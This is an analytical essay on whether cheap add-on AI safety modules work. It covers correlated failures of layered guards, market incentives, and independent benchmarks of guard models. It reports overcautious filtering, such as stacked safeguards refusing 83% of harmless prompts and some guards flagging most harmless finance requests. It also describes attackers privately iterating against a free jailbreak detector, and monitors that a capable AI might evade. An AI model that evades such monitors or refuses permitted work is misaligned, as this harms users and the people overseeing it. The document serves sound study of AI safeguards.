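Suppose two modules each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 10,000 such requests, the first module lets 1,000 through. If the misses are unrelated, 100 requests (1%) get past both. If the second module misses 80% of what the first missed, 800 (8%) get past both. In that case, the deployer has paid for two modules but is only slightly better protected than with one.

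Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two modules that check the same input:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + *ρ* × 9%.

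| Correlation (*ρ*) | Share of the first module's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Harmful requests let through, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 2.8% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 550 |
| 0.78 | 80% | 8% | 800 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 1,000 |

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, even a correlation of 0.2 between their failures nearly triples how often both fail together. The gap between correlated and independent failures grows with more safeguards. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards with the same 10% failure rate. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

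The correlation between cheap modules is likely to be high, partly because some harmful requests are hard for any detector to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in difficulty between requests explained much of the overlap between the safeguards they studied. Many modules are also built on related models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses four public guard models for comparison, and two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis 2.0, come from Meta's Llama family.

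Language models in general seem more likely to make the same mistakes when they share ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer who picks the best module from each of two vendors may not get independent checks. These were general models answering exam questions, and guard models may behave differently.

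Vendors can also pass on blind spots through their lists of what counts as harmful. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that many requests for misinformation fit none of the harm categories that guard models use. Two guards with similar lists will tend to let the same requests through. Guards can also share weak coverage of some languages. One version of Llama Guard flagged fewer than 10% of misinformation requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often above 30–50% in other languages.

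Free modules spread the same weaknesses across many companies. In September 2026, the page for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a small free classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injection, showed about 4.5 million downloads. That overstates the number of users, since one company can download it many times, but the module is clearly popular. If 1,000 deployers each use a different module that misses 10% of attacks, a new attack gets past about 100 of them. If they all use the same module, the attack gets past either all 1,000 or none. The average is still 100, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random. They can download the free module, test variations of an attack in private until one works, and then use it against all 1,000 deployers.

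Stacking can still be worth the money. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that correlation shrinks the gain from a second module without removing it, and in the example above, the drop from 10% to 8% stops another 200 harmful requests. Two software experiments give some support to both sides. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Yet when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

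The test inputs in that experiment were random, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked safeguards both singly and in whole stacks. Wherever they measured a clear difference between a stack's actual performance and the estimate from testing its safeguards separately, the estimate had overstated how well the stack would withstand attack.

Deployers can do better by combining different kinds of protection. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but in different cases from the others. They studied methods that work through training and design, and consider monitoring a promising addition because it works so differently, which favours add-ons. The shop's ceiling on refunds doesn't interpret language, so wording that gets past both the model and its guard still won't get a $24,000 refund past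 the ceiling. Correlated failure is therefore a much better argument against adding a third language filter than against adding a first check on actions.

### Safeguards that a company can switch off

All of these figures assume the modules are running. A deployer can switch off a bolt-on module as easily as it installed it, and faces steady pressure to do so. On the shop's typical day, the filter blocked 18 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones. The manager hears from the 50 customers whose harmless messages were blocked, but not about the harm prevented by blocking the other 18.

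Layering makes this worse because each layer adds its own refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a model with a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, while the unprotected model refused 8%. Those prompts were counterparts to harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably be refused less often, but no shop would tolerate a rate close to 83%.

Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay a "safety tax" among the general conditions under which safety techniques fail. This unwillingness can also make the failures of separate safeguards perfectly correlated. If a manager cancels a contract that covers five filters, all five stop working on the same day, even if they are excellent and work independently of one another.

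Aviation offers an example of what can happen when safety is optional. After incidents with the Airbus A300, a service bulletin described a change to its flight control computers but labelled it "recommended" instead of "mandatory". China Airlines decided to wait until the computers next needed repair. In April 1994, one of its A300s crashed near Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes the crash to the delay.

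Deeper safety work is also vulnerable to pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe how the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost the submarine. A developer in a hurry can shorten safety training, and a deployer that dislikes one model's refusals can rent another model. A module that is easy to remove is also easier to try. Some loosening is sensible, as when Anthropic adjusted Fable's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company is correcting an overcautious filter or giving in to its customers, because it may report fewer blocks in either case.

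### Cheap fixes and deeper work

A partial fix can also remove the pressure for a full one. In June 1972, a cargo door opened on a DC-10 in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and cut the control cables beneath it, but the pilot landed the plane. Federal investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changing the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974, the cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris, and 346 people died. Regulators then ordered changes that removed the hazard, according to *Engineering a Safer World*.

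The book's account of early steam engines is closer to the situation with AI. High-pressure boilers exploded often in the first half of the nineteenth century, and engineers tried adding safety devices. The devices failed because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler until after the middle of the century. Critics of cheap modules fear the same delay in understanding AI if filters make it look safe enough that companies and funders lose interest in finding out why models misbehave.

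There is little direct evidence that cheap modules are displacing other safety work. Burt and colleagues report a habit they see in the industry, and Kroll and colleagues classify it as a known type of mistake, but neither measures how common it is. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of companies' spending on other safety work before and after they bought a module, or of similar companies with and without one. The aviation cases show that substitution can be deadly, but not how often a cheap fix displaces a better one, because cheap fixes that worked don't get written up.

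Add-ons can also only displace safety research that a company would otherwise have done. An online shop with a rented chatbot was never going to do alignment research, so its filter displaces none. The $30 million that investors put into Lasso Security might otherwise have gone into another software company. The concern makes more sense for the few developers that train frontier models, because they have research budgets to cut. Google DeepMind's plan pairs better training with outside monitoring, which shows that a developer can intend to do both, but not which one the company would cut first if money or time ran short.

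## Why buyers and sellers struggle to know a module's quality

A company choosing a filter rarely knows how much harm the filter will prevent, and sometimes the vendor doesn't know either. When the vendor doesn't know, a rule requiring it to disclose what it knows won't help the buyer.

### A hundred good cars and a hundred bad ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, and Americans call a bad one a lemon. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applies the argument to security products. It illustrates the problem with a market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, where only the owners know which are which.

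A buyer with an even chance of getting a good car worth $3,000 or a lemon worth $1,000 will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, but owners of lemons will. Buyers then notice that every car on offer is a lemon, and the price drops to $1,000. No good cars are sold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they knew was good.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought this explained why bad security products tended to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. Schneier (2007), in *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons*, gives the example of Secustick, a USB drive that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker claimed that French intelligence had approved it and that many militaries and banks used it. Its security was poor, but a shopper comparing it with a well-made rival would have seen only the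 claims.

### The same steps for a safety module

Suppose ten vendors offer the online shop a guard model, and the shop can't tell them apart. Five pay people to look for new attacks and retrain their guards every month, which costs $25,000 a year per customer. The other five adapted a free model once and spend $5,000. A good guard would save the shop $30,000 a year and a bad one $10,000.

The shop offers the average, $20,000. At that price careful vendors lose $5,000 on every customer, while careless ones make $15,000, so the careful vendors leave the market or cut their research. As guards get worse, buyers lower their offers towards $10,000, until only bad guards remain. Yet the shop and a careful vendor would both have gained from a sale at $27,000 if the shop could have known the guard's quality.

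Unlike the owner of a good car, a module vendor can make its product worse just by spending less on research. It can lay off the research team while keeping the module's name, web page and last year's test results, and customers may not notice the decline for a long time.

The market doesn't always collapse. If a share *q* of the guards are good, a guard's average value to the shop is $10,000 + $20,000 × *q*, which covers the careful vendors' $25,000 cost once *q* reaches 75%. If careful work cost only $15,000, a share of 25% would be enough. Making good modules cheaper to produce therefore helps them stay on the market, even if buyers still can't tell which ones are good. Making bad modules cheaper doesn't help, and may attract more of them.

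Free modules fit the model less well. Meta doesn't depend on revenue from Llama Guard, so a low price won't drive it out of the market, and a free guard can be good. But a careful specialist now has to convince the shop that its guard is worth $25,000 more than a free download with similar claims.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same point about AI systems generally. Customers who can't judge how risky a system is can't pay more for a safer one, and they have trouble identifying the companies that spend too little on safety. They could wait and see which systems fail, but that exposes them and the public to the failures.

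One reasonable objection to the comparison with cars, from a mailing-list message quoted by Leichter (2007) in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, is that every used car is unique, whereas security products are not. A mechanic's inspection helps one buyer, but a good test of a guard model could help every customer who runs the same version.

This makes the problem easier to solve for modules than for cars, although test results also go out of date faster. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) notes that the quality AI agents claim for their own abilities is probabilistic, depends on context and can drift quickly, all of which is also true of guards. For example, a March test on English customer complaints is weak evidence of how well a November version handles complaints in Igbo.

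### When disclosure works

If vendors know how good their modules are, a trustworthy way to reveal it can repair the market. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) describes a hypothetical motor vehicle department that certifies any car's quality for free. Everyone except the owners of lemons then chooses to disclose their car's quality.

Suppose five vendors' guards catch 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% of attacks, and an honest laboratory will certify each guard's catch rate at no charge. If no vendor discloses its rate, buyers assume each guard catches the average, 77%. The three best guards catch more than that, so their vendors get certificates. Buyers now assume that a guard without a certificate catches 60%, the average of the remaining two, so the vendor at 70% gets a certificate as well. Only the worst guard is left without one, and buyers can infer that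 it is the worst.

A vendor's own announcement is much weaker evidence, because a vendor whose module scores 50% can claim 95% as easily as one whose module does score 95%. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) shows that, in its version of the used car market, a seller can't credibly make any disclosure that would make the market more efficient unless something binds the seller to honesty.

A vendor can signal a module's quality by offering a warranty. Suppose a vendor promises $10,000 for every attack that gets through, and a good guard misses one attack a year while a bad one misses five. The promise costs the good vendor $10,000 a year and the bad vendor $50,000, so a bad vendor would lose money by copying it. The economist Michael Spence described the same condition for education as a signal to employers. A degree distinguishes able workers only if it is easier for them to get than for others.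 But the warranty works only if somebody notices the attacks that got through.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Even when sellers disclose quality honestly, buyers have to use the information well. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a right answer earned 30 coins.

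A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The line-up changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and stick with it, but the share of bad systems stayed the same. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a badge showing each system's measured accuracy. Every good system had a high-accuracy badge, but so did a third of the bad ones, to mimic products that do well on a benchmark and badly in real use. One group also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good ones for certain. Erlei and colleagues tested this full disclosure only when nine out of ten systems were bad, and with 30 people, compared with 50 in each of the other six groups.

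#### What a badge is worth

With six bad systems out of ten, the value of the badge follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(good | high badge) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 / 0.6 = ⅔

Here 0.4 is the share of good systems, all of which have a high badge, and 0.6 is the share of bad ones, a third of which also have one. Out of ten systems, four good ones and two bad ones have high badges, so a person who picks among those six has a two-thirds chance of getting a good one, compared with 40% without badges.

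Erlei and colleagues assumed that people answering for themselves would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 on average and a bad one 4.5. The expected gain from delegating is then:

- without badges: 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = **−3 coins**
- choosing a system with a high badge: ⅔ × 27 + ⅓ × 4.5 − 16.5 = **+3 coins**

So a badge that is wrong about a third of the bad systems still turns a bad bet into a good one.

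#### What people did

Without badges, people learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the share of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, so they delegated too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad.

With badges, people delegated about as often overall but chose better systems when they did. Each of the three tasks had ten decisions and paid at most 300 coins.

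| Bad systems in the pool | Information added | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with names only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | accuracy badge | 36 |
| 60% | accuracy badge | 24 |
| 90% | accuracy badge | 8 (could be chance) |
| 90% | accuracy badge and data quality | 91 |

A gain of 36 coins is a little more than one extra right answer in ten. Erlei and colleagues describe the badges as almost cancelling out a doubling in the share of bad systems, but the effect looks more modest in their regression. Without badges, people earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions when 60% of systems were bad than when 30% were. With badges and 60% bad systems, they still earned 14 fewer coins than the group with 30% bad systems and no badges.

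Even with full disclosure, people delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although they could pick out a system that was right 90% of the time and almost always avoided the bad ones. They earned an average of 147 fewer coins over the whole experiment than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but they didn't test these explanations.

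The experiment supports simple, imperfect quality labels, at least when good products aren't too rare. But the participants bought decision aids, not safety modules. They learned at once whether each answer was right, while a shop may never learn that its filter missed an address. They also knew how often a bad system would carry a good badge, but no guard vendor publishes a comparable figure. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so the experiment couldn't show whether careful vendors would leave the market or careless ones would learn to earn badges.

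Above all, the experimenters knew which systems were good, because they had made them that way.

### When the seller doesn't know either

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that security products are not lemons in Akerlof's sense, because a buyer's ignorance doesn't show that the seller knows any better.

Grigg compares a gate with a burglar alarm. An owner can test a gate by closing it and kicking it, but checking that an alarm sets, resets and beeps doesn't show that it reduces burglaries. Pretending to be a burglar doesn't help much, since the owner doesn't know what burglars know. Hiring a real burglar is awkward, and the owner still couldn't be sure that the burglar was competent, typical and honest about the results. Burglars also look for whatever the alarm misses, so the next one may use a different method, and stopping one burglar is poor evidence that the alarm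 will stop another.

The company that made the alarm has the same difficulty. It knows the circuit works, but it doesn't know what burglars will try next year. Grigg sorts markets by who has the information:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller knows** | ordinary goods | lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | "limes" (insurance) | silver bullets (security) |

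Insurance customers often know more about their own risks than the insurer does, whereas in the used-car market the seller knows more than the buyer. A silver bullet is a product that people present as effective without a sound reason to believe it works.

Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that security is sometimes "even worse than a lemons market", because even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. Herley (2016) gives a logical reason for this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. An observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. For example, one successful jailbreak shows that a guard has a hole, but 10,000 failed attempts don't rule out that another would succeed.

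Grigg probably goes too far in claiming that sellers have *no* advantage. Grigg offers only anecdotes, says that nobody had tested the question, and concedes in a footnote that a seller appears to know what its product can do, though it needs to know only enough to sell it. A guard vendor knows its internal test results, what it trained on, which complaints came in last month and whether anyone still works on updates, while its customers don't. But it can't know how the guard will do against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A single guard can therefore be a lemon in the respects that only the vendor knows about and a silver bullet in those that neither side knows about.

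### Herding toward "best practices"

If nobody knows which products work, companies need some other way to choose. In Grigg's explanation of how they choose, a breach brings the victim bad publicity as well as direct losses such as stolen money. Competitors worry that customers will suspect them too, so they point out how they differ from the victim.

Suppose three shops each use a different filter, A, B or C, and an attacker gets past A. The shops using B and C can now tell reporters that the victim lacked their protection, whether or not B or C would have stopped the attack. The victim can avoid this criticism next time by buying all three filters. The other two shops have the same reason to do so, and soon all three have A, B and C, which people call best practices.

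Buying a useless filter can be rational if all of a shop's rivals use it. Suppose a shop has a 2% chance each year of a public incident, and the publicity would cost it $2 million without the filter and $500,000 with it. Buying the filter saves 2% of $1.5 million, or $30,000 a year on average. If the filter costs $20,000, the shop should buy it even if it never blocks an attack.

Once the set exists, it is hard to change. A shop that drops filter B is easy to blame, even if experts agree that B is useless. A shop that adopts a promising new filter D pressures the others to buy it too, which gives them a reason to ridicule it. Grigg expects the set to change slowly at first and then suddenly, as companies follow each other.

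Attackers don't have to wait for an industry to agree on its defenses. In late 2004, US banking regulators began insisting on two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Grigg, within a year, while the industry was still deciding what to do, somebody had spotted attacks that got around it by taking over the customer's browser.

Anderson describes a related habit among managers, who often buy big-name products they know to be second-rate or even defective, because the name lowers their chance of being fired if something goes wrong. Large security firms' acquisitions of guardrail startups could strengthen this habit, since a filter from Check Point or F5 is easier to defend to a board than the same filter from a company with twelve employees.

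Herding isn't always harmful. If the first filters that companies copy happen to be good, everyone gets good filters, including companies that couldn't have judged them. But nothing in the process favours good filters, and a company that finds a better one has little reason to be the first to adopt it.

### What security buyers said in 2020

The market for ordinary security software is decades older than the market for AI guardrails, but Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) suggests that buyers still couldn't be sure the products worked. Joseph Hubback, a consultant, interviewed more than 100 people for the report. About half were chief information security officers, and the rest included vendors, testers, company leaders and regulators. About 90% saw a problem with how well security technology worked. One security chief said that after buying a product, "we cross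 our fingers and hope the technology will work".

The interviews contain evidence for both theories. One interviewee said some vendors had seen their more secure products sell badly, so their engineers worked on "sell-able" products instead, which is almost exactly the mechanism Akerlof described. But when Hubback asked how organizations judge whether a security product is effective, none referred to a common definition, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think. Since the group included vendors and professional testers, this looks more like Grigg's market, in which even the sellers are unsure.

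Buyers also did little to check quality. Only around 20% of the security chiefs mentioned penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack a product or system, and only a couple spent more than $10,000 a test. Many said they stuck with well-known brands, whether or not the technology worked well. Warranties didn't help much either, because insurers backed some of them based on marketing material, so a weak vendor could get one about as easily as a strong one.

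The 90% figure may be too high. Hubback chose people for their expertise and aimed for a balance of roles, but the sample wasn't random and everyone took part voluntarily. People who are annoyed with their security products may be more willing to spend an hour talking about them. Hubback asked open questions before presenting the economic explanation. Everyone who saw a problem agreed with that explanation, but this is weaker evidence than if they had come up with it themselves.

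Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time. The report discloses this funding, and Hubback kept editorial control. The report lists Garrison among companies that supply both highly secure government customers and private ones, and argues that buyers should demand more rigorous testing, which would presumably suit such a company. It is still useful as a record of what experienced buyers complained about in 2020, but it covers firewalls and malware scanners and can't show what share of today's AI guardrails work. Independent tests that compare advertised with actual performance are better evidence on that.

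### Which modules are lemons and which are silver bullets

The shop could buy products that belong in three of Grigg's four boxes. A product's box depends on how easily somebody can test how well it does its job, and on whether an opponent is trying to defeat it.

| Module | Who can find out how well it works | Closest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on refunds | the buyer, in an afternoon | ordinary good |
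| Filter that masks card numbers | the vendor, and a buyer who runs a modest test | ordinary good or mild lemon |
| Guard model for insults and hate speech | the vendor, and outsiders with enough labelled examples | lemon |
| Detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection | the vendor for known attacks, nobody for new ones | part lemon, part silver bullet |
| Monitor for rare, catastrophic actions by a very capable AI | probably nobody | silver bullet |

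Like the gate, the refund ceiling can be tested by the shop, which can ask the chatbot for a $24,000 refund and see what happens. The shop would still need to check how the ceiling works with the rest of the system, but it doesn't have to trust the vendor about the ceiling itself.

Disclosure should help a lot with hate speech filters, because the vendor has test results, people broadly agree on many of the examples, and most users who write insults aren't studying the filter. A rule that made every vendor report its detection and false positive rates on the same test would give the shop something close to the badges in the experiment.

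The same rule could mislead buyers of a jailbreak detector. A vendor might honestly report that its detector caught 99% of last year's attacks, but buyers could learn little from that figure about an attacker who has downloaded the detector and practised against it. Certification has a similar limit, because certifiers can only pass on what they know. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that firms that check AI systems struggle to find skilled staff and to keep up with the technology.

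#### Products built to pass the test

In some markets, a product's quality can be measured, but measuring it fully is too expensive. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) uses Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example. Regulators had access to the engines and could have measured emissions under different conditions. But no test can cover every way of driving, and Volkswagen knew which conditions the official test used. It designed the engines to run cleanly in the test and pollute more on the road. Some reports described a Fiat diesel whose emission controls switched off after 22 minutes, two minutes longer than the German test.

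Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that, for almost any AI task and any finite test, there is a model that gets every test question right and every other question wrong. Such a model can memorise the test answers and give a wrong answer to everything else. No vendor would sell a guard that bad, but a vendor can easily train on a public set of 1,000 jailbreaks and then advertise its score on them. The vendor may not mean to cheat, since engineers who see the same benchmark every week can come to treat it as the definition of quality.

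If vendors can train a module on the test used to score it, requiring them to publish the score would make the module's quality even harder to judge, because it would reward training on the test. The remedy is to keep the test secret from the vendor or write a new one each time.

#### Producing the missing information

For silver bullets, someone has to find out how good a product is before anyone can disclose it. Grigg suggests paying people who break the product. Anderson and Moore explain that the cost of finding a weakness is a reasonable measure of how secure software is. If a vendor offers $5,000 for a way past its guard and receives 40 in the first week, the guard is weak. Receiving none in six months at $50,000 would give buyers some evidence that the guard is strong, though Herley's point still applies.

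Anderson and Moore also describe a proposal by the economist Rainer Böhme for contracts that pay out depending on whether anyone finds a weakness by a certain date. If a contract that pays $100 for a bypass before year's end trades at $30, traders think the chance is roughly 30%. The shop could compare that figure across guards without understanding any of them. One drawback is that such markets also pay people to look for holes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

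Failures are another source of information. Companies used to keep data breaches secret, because a company that admitted one took the blame while everyone else learned from it. California then required companies that lost personal data to tell the people affected. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed a large breach and its share price fell, and within a month several other organizations had admitted breaches too. Grigg thinks the breaches had always happened and the law made them visible. A similar rule for AI incidents would reveal more about modules if companies also had to report which filters were running at the time.

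Learning from experience works best for common failures. Grigg compares the credit card company Visa, which has millions of breaches a year and pays a small percentage for them, with Barings, a British bank that looked secure until a single breach destroyed it. Visa can learn from its losses which precautions work. A filter for card numbers is also tested every day, but a monitor meant to stop an AI from doing something catastrophic may run for years without an incident. Its customers then can't tell whether it is excellent or has never had anything to catch.

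Vendors of such monitors can at least test them with staged attacks. This is much easier than hiring a burglar to test a house, as in Grigg's example, because a tester can run thousands of attacks on a copy of the system overnight without harming anyone. AI modules are therefore somewhat less like Grigg's silver bullets, products whose quality neither buyer nor seller can judge. But the tester still has to think of the attacks, and a very capable AI trying to get past the monitor might use others.

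## What independent tests show about existing modules

Guard models are among the easier modules to test, because a tester can send thousands of prompts to one and count its mistakes. Published tests show that products differ widely and that a product's score can change a great deal from one set of prompts to the next. The strongest results come from classifiers that Anthropic built for its own models, but Anthropic ran most of those tests itself.

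### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a November 2025 study by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten guard models that anyone can download. Most came from large companies, including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Young sent each guard 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless, and counted how often it flagged the harmful ones and passed the harmless ones. (The study's listed sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but its other figures only fit 510.) He took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145 for the study, so the guards' makers could not have trained on those 145.

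Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first, with 85.3% of its answers right across all 1,445 prompts. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on the 145 new ones, a gap of 57.2 points, as the study states.

| Guard model | Right on public prompts | Right on new prompts | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
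| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

The gaps come partly from how Young assembled the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 32 points, even if it had not been trained on either set.

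This explains most of the gap for LlamaGuard 3 8B, which passed 97% of harmless prompts overall but caught only 22% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would have scored about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. It doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's gap, because Qwen3Guard did about equally well on harmful and harmless public prompts. Calculated from the totals, its catch rate was about 90% on the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the harmful new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts, about 8 points either way, is far too small to explain that drop.

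### Why the scores fall

Young suggests two main explanations. One is overfitting, in which a guard learns patterns that are common in its training examples but don't define harm. Most public test prompts state a harmful aim outright, while many of Young's use the language of business or research. A guard that had learned to spot blunt wording would do well on the public prompts and badly on many of Young's.

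The other explanation is test contamination, in which the guard's training data included the test prompts or close copies of them, perhaps by accident. The guard would then be like a student who had seen the exam, rather than one who had only practised that style of question.

Young's experiment can't separate these explanations, because the 145 prompts are both new and different in style. Testing guards on new prompts in the old, blunt style could separate them. A contaminated guard, which had memorised the test, would do badly on those prompts, while an overfitted guard, which had learned the style, would still do well. This matters to a buyer because an overfitted guard still stops new blunt requests, but a contaminated one may not.

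The new prompts may also be harder, and some of the labels are debatable. One prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Another comes from a customer who missed a shop's 30-day return limit because of a death in the family and asks for a refund. Young classed the first as a borderline case and the second as a manipulative request, and treated most prompts in both groups as ones a guard should block. The people who labelled the prompts agreed almost perfectly, but a guard that passes these two may be working correctly. The online shop would want its refund rules to handle the refund request anyway.

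For these reasons, the 57.2-point drop probably overstates how much worse Qwen3Guard is at judging unfamiliar prompts. But a fall from about 90% to about a third is too large for a few odd labels to explain, and Young's advice to test guards on prompts outside the public collections seems right.

Buyers need to know a guard's detection rate on new prompts and its false positive rate. Young argues that the main measure should be the gap, not overall accuracy. That would be a mistake, because a guard that flipped a coin would score about 50% on both sets and have no gap. LlamaGuard 3 1B, which has one of the smallest gaps in the table, is not far from chance. It flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones.

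### How one number misleads

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guards on a much larger set of more than 100,000 examples. They extracted more than 1,000 specific rules from over 150 official policy documents in eight areas, such as finance, law and social media. For each rule, they used AI models to write examples that break it and similar examples that don't. The finance rules came from bodies such as the US Treasury and the OECD. The harmful requests covered topics such as fraud and money laundering, and Kang and colleagues reworded them to make their purpose less obvious.

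They rank guards mainly by F1, a common score that combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful cases that are flagged. Across the finance data, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had similar F1 scores, 64.6 and 64.1 out of 100, but they made different errors. LlamaGuard 2 caught more of the harmful requests, but it also flagged around three quarters of the harmless ones, while Bedrock Guardrails flagged about one in eight.

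F1 can be even more misleading than that. Half of the test examples are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have 50% precision and 100% detection. Its F1 would be 66.7, higher than either product's, even though it would block every harmless request.

The detection and false positive rates are much more informative side by side. The ranges below cover the five finance documents. In the conversations, the guard receives both the user's request and the AI's reply.

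| Guard | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 76–84% | 69–79% | 75–84% | 92–97% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 42–49% | 44–47% | 57–61% | 53–62% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 35–49% | 9–16% | 35–52% | 3–6% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 75–88% | 2–7% | 7–15% | under 1% |
| WildGuard | 56–85% | under 1% | 50–83% | 1% or less |
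| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 59–80% | under 1% | 43–62% | under 1% |
| Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's text moderation, ShieldGemma 2B | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

The three products in the last row flagged nothing at all, so they had no false positives. LLM Guard, which here uses OpenAI's large GPT-4o model as its classifier, also had a false positive rate close to zero, but it caught most of the fraud. Vendors of either kind of product could truthfully advertise that it almost never flags honest customers.

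The inactive products weren't broken. Azure's filter, for example, caught 11–13% of the harmful social media examples. It probably looks for things like hate and violence, which a request for help with money laundering doesn't contain. This evidence doesn't show that it's a bad product, but it would give no protection to a bank that bought it to stop financial crime.

LlamaGuard 3 1B flagged harmless finance requests about as often as harmful ones, so it did no better than random guessing. This also weakens Kang and colleagues' finding that small guards are sometimes as good as large ones. They based that finding partly on this model's average F1, which was higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's, but random guessing also gets an F1 of about 50 on a balanced test. Their other example is stronger because IBM's 3-billion-parameter guard narrowly beat its 5-billion-parameter one on average,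 and both were far better than chance.

#### The same guard on different data

Granite Guardian 3B was among the best guards on single finance requests, but it missed at least 85% of the harmful conversations. WildGuard's performance hardly changed. Most guards did better on conversations in the computer code and cybersecurity data, which is the basis for Kang and colleagues' headline finding on this point, but in finance most of the guards that caught anything did worse. A company that tested Granite Guardian on single messages and then used it to check whole conversations could find that it misses far more than expected.

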